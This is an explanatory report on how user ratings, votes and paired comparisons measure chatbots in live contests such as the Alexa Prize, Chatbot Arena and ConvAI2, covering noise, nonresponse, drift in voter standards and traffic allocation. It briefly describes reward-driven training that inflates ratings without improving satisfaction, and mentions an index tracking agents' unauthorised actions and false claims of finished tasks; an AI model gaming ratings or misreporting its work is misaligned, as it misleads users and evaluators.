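# User Ratings as a Measure of Chatbots in Live Public Competitions

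## How live chatbot competitions work and what their scores stand for

A live chatbot competition is a public contest in which ordinary people talk to the competing systems and their reactions decide the ranking. In most other tests of language software, a researcher gives a system a fixed list of questions and checks its replies against an answer key. No such key exists for small talk, or for a request to make a letter sound friendlier, so the organiser of a live competition relies on the reactions of the people who had the conversation. These reactions are recorded as star ratings, votes or sometimes just the length of the conversation. Each of these is a satisfaction proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for how satisfied the users are. The best-known examples of live competitions are Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams that Amazon announced in 2016, and Chatbot Arena,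 a website that academic researchers opened in 2023 to rank large language models.

### One user's path through the 2017 Alexa Prize

In the summer of 2017, anyone with an Alexa speaker could start a conversation with a chatbot by saying "Alexa, let's chat". A short message explained that universities were building the chatbots, which Amazon called socialbots, and told the user how to end the conversation. Amazon's software then connected the user to one of fifteen socialbots, chosen at random but with unequal odds until the semifinals. Every team had to use the same opening phrase and leave out its own name, so users could not favour a particular university. Users could talk about almost anything, including films and politics, and leave at any moment. By the end of the semifinals, the median conversation lasted 1 minute 35 seconds, while the contest's stated goal was 20 minutes.

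After the user said "stop", Alexa asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" The user could answer with one to five stars and add a spoken comment. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's account of the first year, reports that many users preferred answers such as "three and a half", and that Amazon changed the software to accept fractions. Users could also skip the rating, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019), a doctoral thesis by a member of the winning team.

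Users' star ratings counted towards the result during the semifinals, from July 1 to August 15. Two socialbots reached the final solely on their average user rating. Amazon chose a third after considering the judgments of more than a thousand employee volunteers, various conversation statistics and the team's technical paper.

Judges, rather than the public, decided the final. According to Fang, one person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened, and the conversation ended when two of the judges had pressed a stop button. Each judge then gave a score from 1 to 5. Three people took turns as the talker, and each held two conversations with every finalist, so each finalist had six conversations and eighteen scores. Sounding Board, from the University of Washington, won with an average score of 3.17 and an average conversation length of 10 minutes 22 seconds. The target for the grand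 challenge was 20 minutes and at least 4 out of 5 (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018, *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*).

The 3.17 from the final is not directly comparable with the 3.45 that the three finalists had by then reached with the public, so the lower score doesn't show that the final went badly. Both groups used the same five-star scale, but judges listened to somebody else's conversation and decided when to stop it, while users at home rated conversations of their own.

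### A vote in Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt of their choice. Two models answer side by side under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", and the visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. The original design has four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

Chatbot Arena users vote for the better of two answers instead of giving stars, though stars would be simpler to average. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the founders describe the platform, explains that a consistent grading standard is hard to set across so many people. One user's four stars may be another's three. Choosing the better of two answers needs no shared scale, and a statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, can turn many such choices into one ranking. By January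 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes. They voted early in their conversations, which averaged 1.3 turns in that data, compared with about 12 in a month of Alexa Prize conversations that Amazon researchers analysed.

Unlike the other voting options, the "both are bad" button records an absolute judgment. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models this difference using qA and qB, the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r, the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter presses "both are bad" when max(qA, qB) < r, and otherwise votes according to which of qA and qB is larger. A vote for A therefore gives information about the gap between the two answers but very little about how far either is above r, so a model could win nearly all its battles while leaving its users barely satisfied.

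### From a feeling to a conclusion

People routinely describe four different things as "what users prefer": a user's feeling about a chatbot, the rating the user gives, the published average and the conclusion a reader draws from it. Suppose a user enjoys talking about films with a socialbot, gets annoyed near the end and gives it three stars. Amazon averages that rating with thousands of others and posts, say, 3.13. A reader sees a rival at 3.06 and concludes that the first socialbot is the better one to have at home.

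*Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, 2018) examined a month of conversations with the six top-ranked socialbots. One, rated 3.13, drew on 904 distinct topic keywords across all its conversations, while another, rated 3.06, drew on 3,022, so the higher-rated one was far more repetitive. Most users talked to any given socialbot a handful of times at most, so they had little chance to notice. Their ratings may have been fair to a single conversation, but they did not measure what the socialbot would be like to use over a long period.

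Organisers and entrants usually worry about three more specific faults, which do their damage at different points between the feeling and the conclusion.

Noise is variation in individual reports that follows no pattern and has nothing to do with the system. Two people who felt much the same may say "three" and "five", or the speech recogniser may mishear a number, so ratings don't always match what users felt. Guo and colleagues call the live ratings very noisy and give an average standard deviation of about 1.52 stars within each socialbot, on a scale that spans four stars. Some of that spread surely reflects real differences between conversations, since the same socialbot can have a good one and then a dreadful one. Averaging reduces the effect of both kinds of variation. Assuming the ratings are independent, the standard error of an average (its typical distance from the value that endless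 ratings would give) is 1.52 divided by the square root of the number of ratings, or 0.15 stars with 100 ratings and 0.015 with 10,000. With 100 ratings each, the gap between averages of 3.13 and 3.06 could easily be due to chance.

Confounding is worse, because more data does not remove it. A confounder is something other than the systems' quality, such as the date of the votes, that differs between the groups compared and affects their scores. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions were fixed throughout. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appears among votes from the same voter, identified by network address, which a family or an office may share. It holds for models with openly published weights, so it does not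 depend on vendors' assurances that their models stayed the same. Someone who compared one model's rejection rate in 2023 with another's in 2024 could therefore wrongly conclude that the later model was worse, even though the voters reported what they felt and the percentages were correct, because people had become harder to please. The comparative votes were much more stable, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

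Gaming is deliberate action, by an entrant or its supporters, that raises a published score without making the product more satisfying. The case people usually cite dates from April 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena organisers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised to optimise for human preference. They attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of their policy, added the version Meta had released on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and announced a rule change. Whatever Meta intended, the voters had picked the answers they liked, but readers could easily mistake the entry's score for that of the model they were able to download. Organised voting also weakens the connection between voters' experiences and the published score, but more crudely, by adding votes that reflect nobody's experience.

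### When the rating is also the training target

Developers use user ratings to train chatbots as well as to measure them. The training often uses a reward model, which learns to predict the ratings and whose predictions then guide the chatbot. The faults of this proxy become more serious when it is used for both purposes.

A toy model shows why training on ratings distorts results more than using them only to rank finished systems. In the model, a rating is R = S + bx + e, where S is the user's satisfaction, x is a trait of the chatbot that affects ratings but not satisfaction, b is the strength of that effect and e is noise. If ratings are used only for ranking, x varies between systems more or less by accident, and a few systems land a little too high or too low. Once a team trains on R, raising x is rewarded as well as raising S. For example, with invented numbers, a week of work on wrong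 answers might raise both satisfaction and the rating by 0.1 stars, while a week spent on x might raise the rating by 0.3 and leave satisfaction unchanged. A team that goes by ratings would work on x, and a training algorithm would favor x thousands of times over without anyone deciding that it should. The competition also scores systems by R, so it would move the resulting system up the table. Only a measure used in neither the training nor the scoring would reveal that satisfaction had not improved.

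Confounders enter the training data in the same way. If voters in 2024 reject answers they would have accepted in 2023, a developer who pools "both are bad" votes from the two years trains on two standards under one label.

MILABOT, the University of Montreal's entry in the 2017 Alexa Prize, is an early example of using user ratings both to score a chatbot and to train it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the system as a collection of response models with a trained selector that chooses among their replies. The team trained the selector on crowdsourced data and real conversations with Alexa users, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to reward. The system was thus trained to maximise users' ratings, partly through a reward model.

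Other teams also optimised for user ratings, with or without an algorithm. Amazon sent every team its ratings and comments daily to help it improve its socialbot, and a student who rewrites the greeting after reading last night's scores is optimising for ratings too. The three finalists' ratings rose from 2.77 to 3.45 over the competition, and some evidence that doesn't depend on user ratings also suggests that the socialbots improved. Trained annotators counted the replies that were incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. Ram and colleagues put that share at between 20.8% and 28.6% during the semifinals and at 11.21% for the finalists just before the final. The earlier range seems to cover all fifteen socialbots, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the drop is consistent with the rise in ratings.

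### Where the competitions stand in late 2026

The Alexa Prize for socialbots appears to have stopped, though Amazon does not seem to have announced a formal end. The latest round was SocialBot Grand Challenge 5. Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* scheduled its final results for August 2023, and Amazon Science reported that a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, won. Amazon's more recent university contest is the Nova AI Challenge. Its *Call for Proposals* invited up to ten teams to compete from December 2025 to October 2026. Instead of socialbots, those teams build agents for complex coding tasks, according to NW Quantum's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*.

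Chatbot Arena, by contrast, has become a company, now called Arena. It began under LMSYS, a collaboration of several universities, and later became a separate project called LMArena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). In 2026 the company claimed more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. It also sells AI laboratories detailed analysis of how their models perform with voters. Some of the laboratories whose models it ranks may therefore be its customers, which matters to anyone who relies on the ranking but does not show that the ranking is biased.

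The basic vote has changed little. Visitors still compare two anonymous answers and see the models' names afterwards, and Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) adds that the site draws new models after each vote. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy since April 30, a model can join the leaderboard only if it has at least 1,000 votes and is either generally available to the public or covered by a written commitment to release it soon. The policy also lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and provides for sharing the conversations with those developers to help improve the models. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that their votes shape the leaderboards and that some of their feedback goes to developers.

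Arena also ranks image and video generators and, more recently, agents that carry out tasks in several steps. On October 8, 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* introduced an Alignment Index. According to UA.News, the index covers behaviour such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A user who never finds out about such behaviour may well give the system a good rating.

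## Choosing the question, the raters and the ratings that count

Before anyone talks to a chatbot, the organiser of a live competition has to decide what to ask raters, who the raters will be and which ratings to count. Each decision can change a chatbot's average rating by more than the gap between competitors ranked next to each other, and each changes what a win shows about the chatbot.

### The wording of the question

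*On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) reports three different average ratings for the same socialbots in the 2017 Alexa Prize. All users who gave a rating gave an average of 3.0 stars, and those who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice gave an average of 2.8. Amazon also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate their conversations on engagement, meaning how interesting they were. They scored more than 10,000 conversations and gave an average of 2.4.

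Amazon's researchers suspected that people who deliberately look for interest in a conversation find less of it than people who rate the experience as a whole. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the figures, because the recruits were different people from the ordinary users and also answered a different question. People who agree to evaluate a chatbot may be harsher critics, and they may have rated conversations that ordinary users would have abandoned without leaving a rating. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the people, Amazon would have needed ordinary users who answered the engagement question and recruits who answered the usual one. An organiser can run the ordinary-user half of this comparison with little extra work by having the software randomly pick one of the two questions at the end of each ordinary conversation.

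The gap matters less when a contest only has to rank the socialbots. The recruits' average ratings and the ordinary users' averages had a correlation of 0.93 out of a possible 1, so socialbots that did well with one group also did well with the other, though close rivals could still change places. The gap matters much more when a contest sets a fixed target. The grand challenge required a rating of at least 4 out of 5, and how far a socialbot is from that mark depends heavily on who rates it and what they think they are rating.

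A broad question also leaves users to choose their own criteria. Venkatesh and colleagues observe that one user may give a socialbot five stars for being funny while another finds it ignorant. They also observe that some people wanted accurate answers and others wanted a friendly listener. Small changes of wording may matter too. The 2017 question was how users felt about speaking with the socialbot again, whereas Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, give the 2018 question as "how likely would you talk to this social bot again?" Someone can feel warmly about a chatbot without intending to talk to it again. An organiser who changes the question between seasons should therefore not compare the averages.

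### People who leave without rating

Alexa Prize users could end a conversation without rating it. Venkatesh and colleagues' rough counts of millions of conversations and hundreds of thousands of ratings suggest that a great many conversations, perhaps most, went unrated. Serban and colleagues, who developed MILABOT, excluded unrated conversations from their experiments and acknowledged that this would inevitably bias the results. They thought that users who gave no rating had probably been dissatisfied or had expected something else, such as music or a game.

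None of these papers works out how much users who don't give ratings could change the average. Suppose, for example, that half of all users give a rating and that their ratings average 3.0. If all the other users would have given one star, the average over everyone would be (3.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.0. If they would all have given five, it would be (3.0 + 5.0) / 2 = 4.0. From the ratings alone, we can tell only that the true average is between 2.0 and 4.0.

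More generally, if a share p of users give ratings that average m, the average over all users lies between pm + (1 − p) and pm + 5(1 − p). The width of that range is 4(1 − p), so it depends only on the response rate, not on the number of users. If two socialbots both have response rate p and their published averages differ by d stars, the order of their averages over all users is certain only when pd is greater than 4(1 − p), or p > 4 / (4 + d). With a gap of 0.2 stars, more than 95% of users would have to give a rating.

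No public contest is likely to reach a 95% response rate. It is also unlikely that every silent user adored one socialbot and loathed the other, but a much smaller difference between silent users and raters can still change the result. Suppose silent users would have given one star less, on average, than users who rated the same socialbot. A socialbot with a published average of 3.0 and a response rate of 70% would then average 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 2.7 across all its users. A rival with a published average of 3.1 and a response rate of 40% would average 0.4 × 3.1 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 2.5. The rival wins on published ratings because a larger share of its users were dissatisfied and left without rating. Organisers should publish each system's response rate beside its average, and should distrust a narrow win by a system that few of its users rated.

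Serban and colleagues mention having third parties rate every conversation as a possible remedy. This would fill in the missing ratings, but with the opinions of people other than the users. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, asked annotators to estimate how satisfied the user had been in 929 Alexa Prize conversations that the users themselves had rated. The annotators' estimates had a correlation of only 0.22 with the users' own ratings. Annotators could still be useful for comparing systems, since their errors may largely cancel over thousands of conversations if they misjudge every socialbot in much the same way. But the test also left out conversations of fewer than five utterances, so it is still unknown how well annotators can judge the satisfaction of people who give up quickly, who are the users whose ratings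 are missing.

Software that predicts the missing ratings has a related weakness. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a model on about 60,000 rated conversations, using features such as the words spoken and the conversation's length, and its predictions correlated at about 0.35 with the real ratings. Such a model learns only from people who chose to rate, so it has no examples that would show whether silent users judge the same conversation more harshly.

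### People who come back

Amazon and the MILABOT team treated returning users in opposite ways. Amazon computed a separate average for what it called frequent users, people with at least two conversations with a particular socialbot. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that these users' ratings vary less and that the users are better calibrated, meaning that they have a steadier idea of what a three-star conversation is like. MILABOT's developers discarded every score from a user who had already rated their system, so each person counted once. Serban and colleagues reasoned that a good first conversation might make the user generous the second time, and that people who return probably have more free time and more patience with socialbots than others.

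Amazon's frequent users were less generous than its users as a whole, averaging 2.8 stars against 3.0, though it was reasonable to worry about the opposite. Random assignment may explain part of the difference. Users could not choose their socialbot, and if fifteen were equally likely, a second conversation would reach the same one only one time in fifteen. Amazon's unequal odds raised that chance somewhat, but people who met one socialbot twice had probably used the whole service heavily and met many of its rivals. They had also had time to notice repetition. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than votes from people with less experience.

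Amazon's average for frequent users measures how a socialbot strikes people who already know it and other socialbots, which is closer to what a household would want to know before using one every evening. MILABOT's scores measure first impressions among whoever used it that week. The team was comparing versions of its own system, and first impressions from separate people are better evidence for that because a previous conversation with one version can't affect the score of another. Neither figure includes people who tried a socialbot once, didn't rate it and gave up on socialbots altogether.

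An organiser can use the ratings of both groups. Amazon included all users' average rating and frequent users' average rating among the ten criteria in its combined measure of quality. For each criterion, a socialbot earned a point if it came within the margin of error of the two socialbots that users had rated highest. In the example that Venkatesh and colleagues print, one of seven socialbots earns the point for frequent users' ratings but not for all users' ratings. The sensible course is to record how often each person has taken part, publish the two averages separately and say before the contest which one decides the prize.

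### Volunteers and paid raters

Paying people to talk to chatbots removes some of these problems, because an organiser can require paid workers to finish the conversation and answer the question. The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2) tried both paid and unpaid raters in 2018, and its results show the advantages and drawbacks of each.

Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, describe a contest in small talk between strangers. Each chatbot and each human received a short profile with facts such as "I like to ski", and the two had to get to know each other in character. Twenty-three teams entered. The organisers used automatic measures to pick seven of them for human evaluation, and six went ahead. Volunteers chatted with the systems through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Separately, the organisers paid workers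 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to hold conversations of four to six turns and rate their enjoyment of each from 1 to 4. Each system received 100 of these paid evaluations.

The organisers regarded the volunteer setting as closer to real use of a chatbot, but they disregarded its results completely. Many volunteers had typed nonsense or insults or ignored the instructions, and they had no systematic way to separate these conversations from the good ones. In one example, a person typed little except "Bye", over and over, and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5, while a pleasant conversation about dogs got 4. The volunteers also rated more harshly overall than the paid workers, and fewer of their conversations were long and consistent.

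So the paid workers alone decided the prize. Lost in Conversation won with 3.11 out of 4, ahead of Hugging Face with 2.68, although Hugging Face had come first on every automatic measure. Human partners, rated in the same way, scored 3.48. The order stayed the same after the organisers corrected the scores for differences in generosity between workers. Two annotators then rated a sample of the two leaders' conversations without knowing which system was which. One gave Lost in Conversation an average of 2.78 and Hugging Face 2.47, and the other gave them 2.71 and 2.

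The annotators' comments suggested that this was because Hugging Face's system asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations it began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 for human partners. The winner repeated itself more, with only 86% of its replies unique across the logs, compared with 97% for Hugging Face. Dinan and colleagues remark that such repetition could tire the users of a deployed chatbot but probably made no difference in the short paid conversations. Volunteers who stayed for half an hour might have rated the winner lower for it, but the organisers could not separate them from the spam.

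The paid workers also had to tell the chatbot's profile from a randomly chosen one, and this task ranked the systems quite differently. ADAPT Centre's system came last for enjoyment, with 1.6, but 93% of workers identified its profile correctly, slightly more than the winner's 90%. Hugging Face would have won on this measure, with 98%. The organisers often saw systems repeat their profile sentences almost word for word, which makes the profile easy to identify but the conversation dull.

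ConvAI2's organisers were probably right to discard the volunteer scores, since any filter devised after the scores were in could have favoured one entrant. A future organiser can do better by writing the filter before collecting any ratings. It might, for example, exclude conversations in which the user sends the same message three times. Somebody who doesn't know which chatbot is involved should apply it. Even then, the filter would protect the worst chatbots if it removed conversations in which users typed nonsense because the chatbot had just done so.

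### A score or a comparison

All the Alexa Prize and ConvAI2 ratings discussed so far are scores on a fixed scale, and Amazon had evidence that such scores hide preferences. In five studies, it asked people to rate conversations with three socialbots from 1 to 5. Venkatesh and colleagues report that people who gave several socialbots the same score still had a clear order of preference among them. They do not say how many people took part or how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the scale has only whole stars, a person who would give one conversation 3.4 and another 2.6 will give both a 3, and the ratings will not record the preference.

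Many users also give the highest possible rating. Liang and colleagues studied 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the socialbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize, and found that 44% of users had given five stars. About 11% had given one star and another 11% two. An expert rated 50 randomly chosen five-star conversations and gave 27 of them four stars or fewer. All the conversations were ten turns long, and the researchers had chosen films because that topic produced more coherent conversations, so other samples might have a smaller share of five-star ratings. Still, when nearly half of users give the maximum, their ratings can't be used to tell which of those conversations were better.

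The researchers then showed about 400 pairs of these conversations to two experts, who judged which conversation in each pair would leave a user more likely to come back. The experts agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they disagreed with the users' star ratings in about a third of the pairs. When the two ratings differed by one star, the experts preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figure fell to 38% for a difference of two stars, 22% for three and 16% for four.

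Liang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they treat the experts' comparisons as the standard and the users' stars as a noisy version of it. The experts read the conversations afterwards, and one of them had spent more than a year on an Alexa Prize team, paying particular attention to the ratings. Their agreement shows that two trained people read a transcript in the same way, and Kim's annotators show how badly outsiders can misread a user's satisfaction. Some of the disagreement between experts and users must be noise, but some may reflect real satisfaction that doesn't show in the text. The study supports the narrower claims that people make comparisons more consistently than they give scores, and that a single star rating is a poor guide to a single conversation. Liang and colleagues accept that a large number of noisy ratings can still show which of two systems is better.

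Users can compare two written answers side by side on a screen, but comparing two spoken conversations takes twice as long as having one, and they have to remember the first. Many studies avoid this by showing people single replies to the same opening. Liang and colleagues point out that this keeps differences in raters' generosity from affecting the result but misses everything that happens over several turns. In a voice contest, star ratings may be all that most users are willing to give, but the organiser can at least ask a few recruits to talk to two socialbots in a row and say which they preferred.

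### How judgments of unchanged models drifted

Scores have another disadvantage in any competition that lasts for months, because people's idea of an acceptable answer can change. The best evidence comes from Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models, which let Chen and colleagues follow both absolute and comparative judgments. They compare each pair of models only with itself over time, so the arrival of weaker or stronger models on the site does not affect the trend. If voters rejected both answers from a given pair more often in June than in March, for example, that change counts towards the trend.

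Voters became much harder to please over time but kept preferring the same models. Within the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or by 1.91 points a month in 2024 alone. The share of ties hardly changed, so the increase came almost entirely at the expense of votes for one answer or the other. The stronger model's share of those decisive votes changed by 0.00 points a month in 2024. Given the margin of error, that share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points in total over those seven months or so, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points.

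The finding that the ranking was stable applies to 2024, not to the whole period. During 2023 the stronger model's share fell at one stage to 9.4 points below its May level, on few votes and a small set of early models, and it settled only from December. The voting options don't guarantee stability either. When voters' standards rise, pairs of mediocre answers drop out of the decisive votes. If voters had been closest to guessing on those pairs, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes would rise, but evidently this didn't happen much in 2024.

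Something other than the voters could have caused the rise. People might have started asking harder questions, companies might have changed how they ran supposedly fixed models, or a new page layout might have drawn attention to the button. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by repeating the calculation on subsets of the votes or with statistical adjustments.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
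|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompt | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Dated versions from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 |
| Models with openly published weights | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between changes to the page | 1.03 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
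| Same voter and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, per month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise is smaller in some rows, which suggests that prompts, model operation or the page may account for part of it, but it remains in every row. Across all 28 versions of the calculation that test these explanations, the estimate lies between 0.97 and 2.61. Only one estimate falls short of statistical significance, and it is based on a small set of frequently repeated prompts.

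The rows about voters show that the same people became harsher, so the change was not simply a matter of sceptics replacing patient enthusiasts. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so people seem to have raised their standards partly elsewhere, perhaps by using other chatbots. Voters who had just seen a better model in their previous battle were no more likely to reject the next pair, so the change looks like people slowly getting used to a technology that was improving quickly. By August 2024, a typical model on the site had an expected score of about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles, compared with 19.4% at the start.

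The data can't establish that explanation firmly. The models' average quality rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew over the same months would fit equally well. Voters may reject more answers because their standards have risen or because they read more closely, and the votes don't show which. The log contains no text, so nobody can check whether the prompts changed in ways the labels miss. Arena's voters are also unusual because they chose to come and compare chatbots. The data end in August 2024, so the study can't show whether standards have kept rising at that pace with today's far stronger models.

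The most useful part of the study for an organiser is a correction that keeps some unchanged models in the competition as references and subtracts whatever drift they show. To test it, Chen and colleagues took eighteen frequently judged models one at a time. For each, they set aside all votes that involved the model, estimated from the remaining unchanged pairs how much harsher voters had become each month, and subtracted that amount from the model's own results. Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen appeared to be getting worse, and the average decline across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. Three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall, so the correction works well for most models but is not exact for every one.

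Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's rejection rate rises from 15% to 22% between January and May, while the rate for the reference pairs rises by 6 points. Voters' rising standards then account for 6 of the model's 7 points, and only the remaining point might reflect a real decline. The reference pairs still get new prompts every day. Fixed prompts with stored answers would be a stricter reference because the task would also stay the same.

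Star ratings are also absolute judgments, so they may drift in the same way, though this study did not test that. If Alexa users' standards rose during the summer of 2017, the finalists' rising averages understate how much they improved. Amazon could have checked this by keeping one socialbot in the pool unchanged, which would also have let it separate rising standards from changes in who was calling. The corrected figure should appear beside the raw one, not replace it, because users whose needs have grown are less satisfied, and anyone deciding what to offer them next needs to know that.

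Chen and colleagues also suggest asking two questions after every comparison, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Arena's current buttons make voters choose between these judgments. Someone who presses "both are bad" gives no preference, so as standards rise, the ranking loses votes that could have distinguished the models. Asking both questions would recover those votes but require another click, and the unrated Alexa conversations show that people often leave before answering even one question.

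## Sharing out live traffic among the competing systems

In a live competition, the organiser's software assigns each new user's conversation to one of the competitors. A competitor that gets more of this live traffic has more data to learn from, and one that gets it at a different time may face different people. How the organiser divides the traffic can therefore change the ranking even when every user rates honestly.

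### What random assignment guarantees

Alexa users were assigned a socialbot at random. If they had chosen their own, one team might have attracted computer scientists and another mostly children, and the two average ratings would not have been comparable. Let Y(b) be the rating that a particular user would give socialbot b. Because the assignment does not depend on who the user is, the people who meet b are a random sample of everyone who starts a conversation at that time, even in traits that nobody has measured, such as patience. Apart from chance, their average rating therefore equals the average of Y(b) over everyone who starts a conversation then.

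The odds of being assigned a user don't have to be equal for every socialbot. If one always gets 10% of users at random and another always gets 5%, both meet the same mix of people, though the second's average rating is less precise. The mix can differ if the odds change over time. Fixed odds equalize the mix among everyone who starts a conversation, but not necessarily among the smaller group who leave a rating. Comparing the averages also assumes that a user's rating of one socialbot doesn't depend on which others are in the contest.

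### Amazon's switch from rating-based to equal traffic

Early in the 2017 Alexa Prize, the fifteen socialbots varied widely in quality, and Amazon did not want to send too many users to the worst of them. Ram and colleagues describe a weighted lottery in which a socialbot's chance of being assigned a user was proportional to its average user rating, computed over several timescales, and fell if the socialbot had trouble handling the load. They report that users had a significantly better experience on average than they would have had with an even split, and that every socialbot still got enough conversations to improve. Amazon gave all the socialbots equal traffic in the semifinals, when ratings counted towards the result.

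Ram and colleagues give no figure for the improvement, but proportional odds do little for users unless the competitors are far apart. Suppose two socialbots average 2 and 4 stars. With equal traffic, users give an average of 3.0. With proportional odds, two thirds of users meet the stronger socialbot, so the average rises to 3.33. If the two socialbots average 2.8 and 3.2, the same rule raises the average from 3.0 to only 3.013. In general, the gain equals the variance of the competitors' averages divided by their mean. Equal traffic therefore lowers the average rating considerably when the field is very uneven but hardly at all when the competitors are close, which is also when the organiser most needs precise scores. Some of Amazon's gain may have come from sending fewer people to overloaded socialbots, whatever their ratings.

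Sending more traffic to higher-rated socialbots gives users a better experience but leaves weaker teams with less data. In the example with 2 and 4 stars, the weaker team gets half as many conversations and comments as its rival, although it has more to fix. The stronger team can use its extra data to improve further and get still more traffic. Equal traffic from July 1 let Amazon measure the socialbots fairly as they were then, but it did not make up for the conversations weaker teams had missed in May and June. The handicap was probably modest, since a socialbot with half the leader's rating still got half the leader's traffic. A steeper rule would please more users but leave the weakest teams with very little to learn from.

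### A holiday week and a school week

When the odds of being assigned to each system change during a contest, overall averages can mislead even though users are still assigned at random, because the mix of users changes from week to week. Khatri and colleagues report that Alexa Prize traffic varied widely with the season, the day of the week and the time of day, and sometimes rose sharply around marketing events. MILABOT's developers thought that more children used their system during the summer holidays than after school had started, which is one reason they ran the versions they were comparing at the same time.

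Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally good socialbots both average 3.3 stars in a holiday week and 2.9 in a school week. Socialbot A gets 80% of its traffic in the holiday week, perhaps because its rival is overloaded, and socialbot B gets only 20% of its traffic then. Their overall averages are:

- A: 0.8 × 3.3 + 0.2 × 2.9 = 3.22
- B: 0.2 × 3.3 + 0.8 × 2.9 = 2.98

Both socialbots average 3.3 stars in the first week and 2.9 in the second. A's apparent overall lead of 0.24 stars arises only because the week is a confounder. If the organiser wants one figure for each socialbot, it can weight the two weeks equally, which gives both 3.1.

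This correction makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If each socialbot has 1,000 ratings and the spread of ratings is the same in both weeks, the variance of the corrected gap is proportional to 1/800 + 1/200 = 0.00625. If each socialbot had received 500 ratings a week, the variance would be proportional to 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004. The organiser would need about 56% more ratings to get the same precision as with an even split.

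The weights given to each week also matter if A is better with children and B with adults. A would then win the holiday week and lose the school week, and the overall winner would depend on the weights. An organiser should choose them before the contest, or avoid most of this problem by keeping the odds of assignment to each system constant while ratings count.

### When earlier ratings decide who gets traffic

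Sending more users to higher-rated chatbots can distort average ratings even if the users never change. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that options tend to look worse than they are when those with good early results get more data. Their smallest worked example has two options and three observations. In a chatbot version, A and B each satisfy half of their users. One user tries A, another tries B, and a third goes to the one with the better record, or to A if they are tied.

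| A's first user | B's first user | Chatbot for the third user | A's expected share of satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Satisfied | A | 75% |
| Satisfied | Dissatisfied | A | 75% |
| Dissatisfied | Satisfied | B | 0% |
| Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | A | 25% |

The four cases are equally likely, so A's expected score is 43.75%, although it really satisfies 50% of users. B's expected score is the same. When A has a lucky start, it gets another user, whose rating tends to bring its average back towards 50%. In the third row it has an unlucky start and gets no more users, so its bad score stays.

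The bias can differ between competitors. If a and b are the true shares of satisfied users, A's bias in this example is −½a(1 − a)b and B's is −½b(1 − b)(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, A's measured share is on average 3.6 percentage points too low and B's only 0.8, so A's average lead shrinks from 10 points to 7.2.

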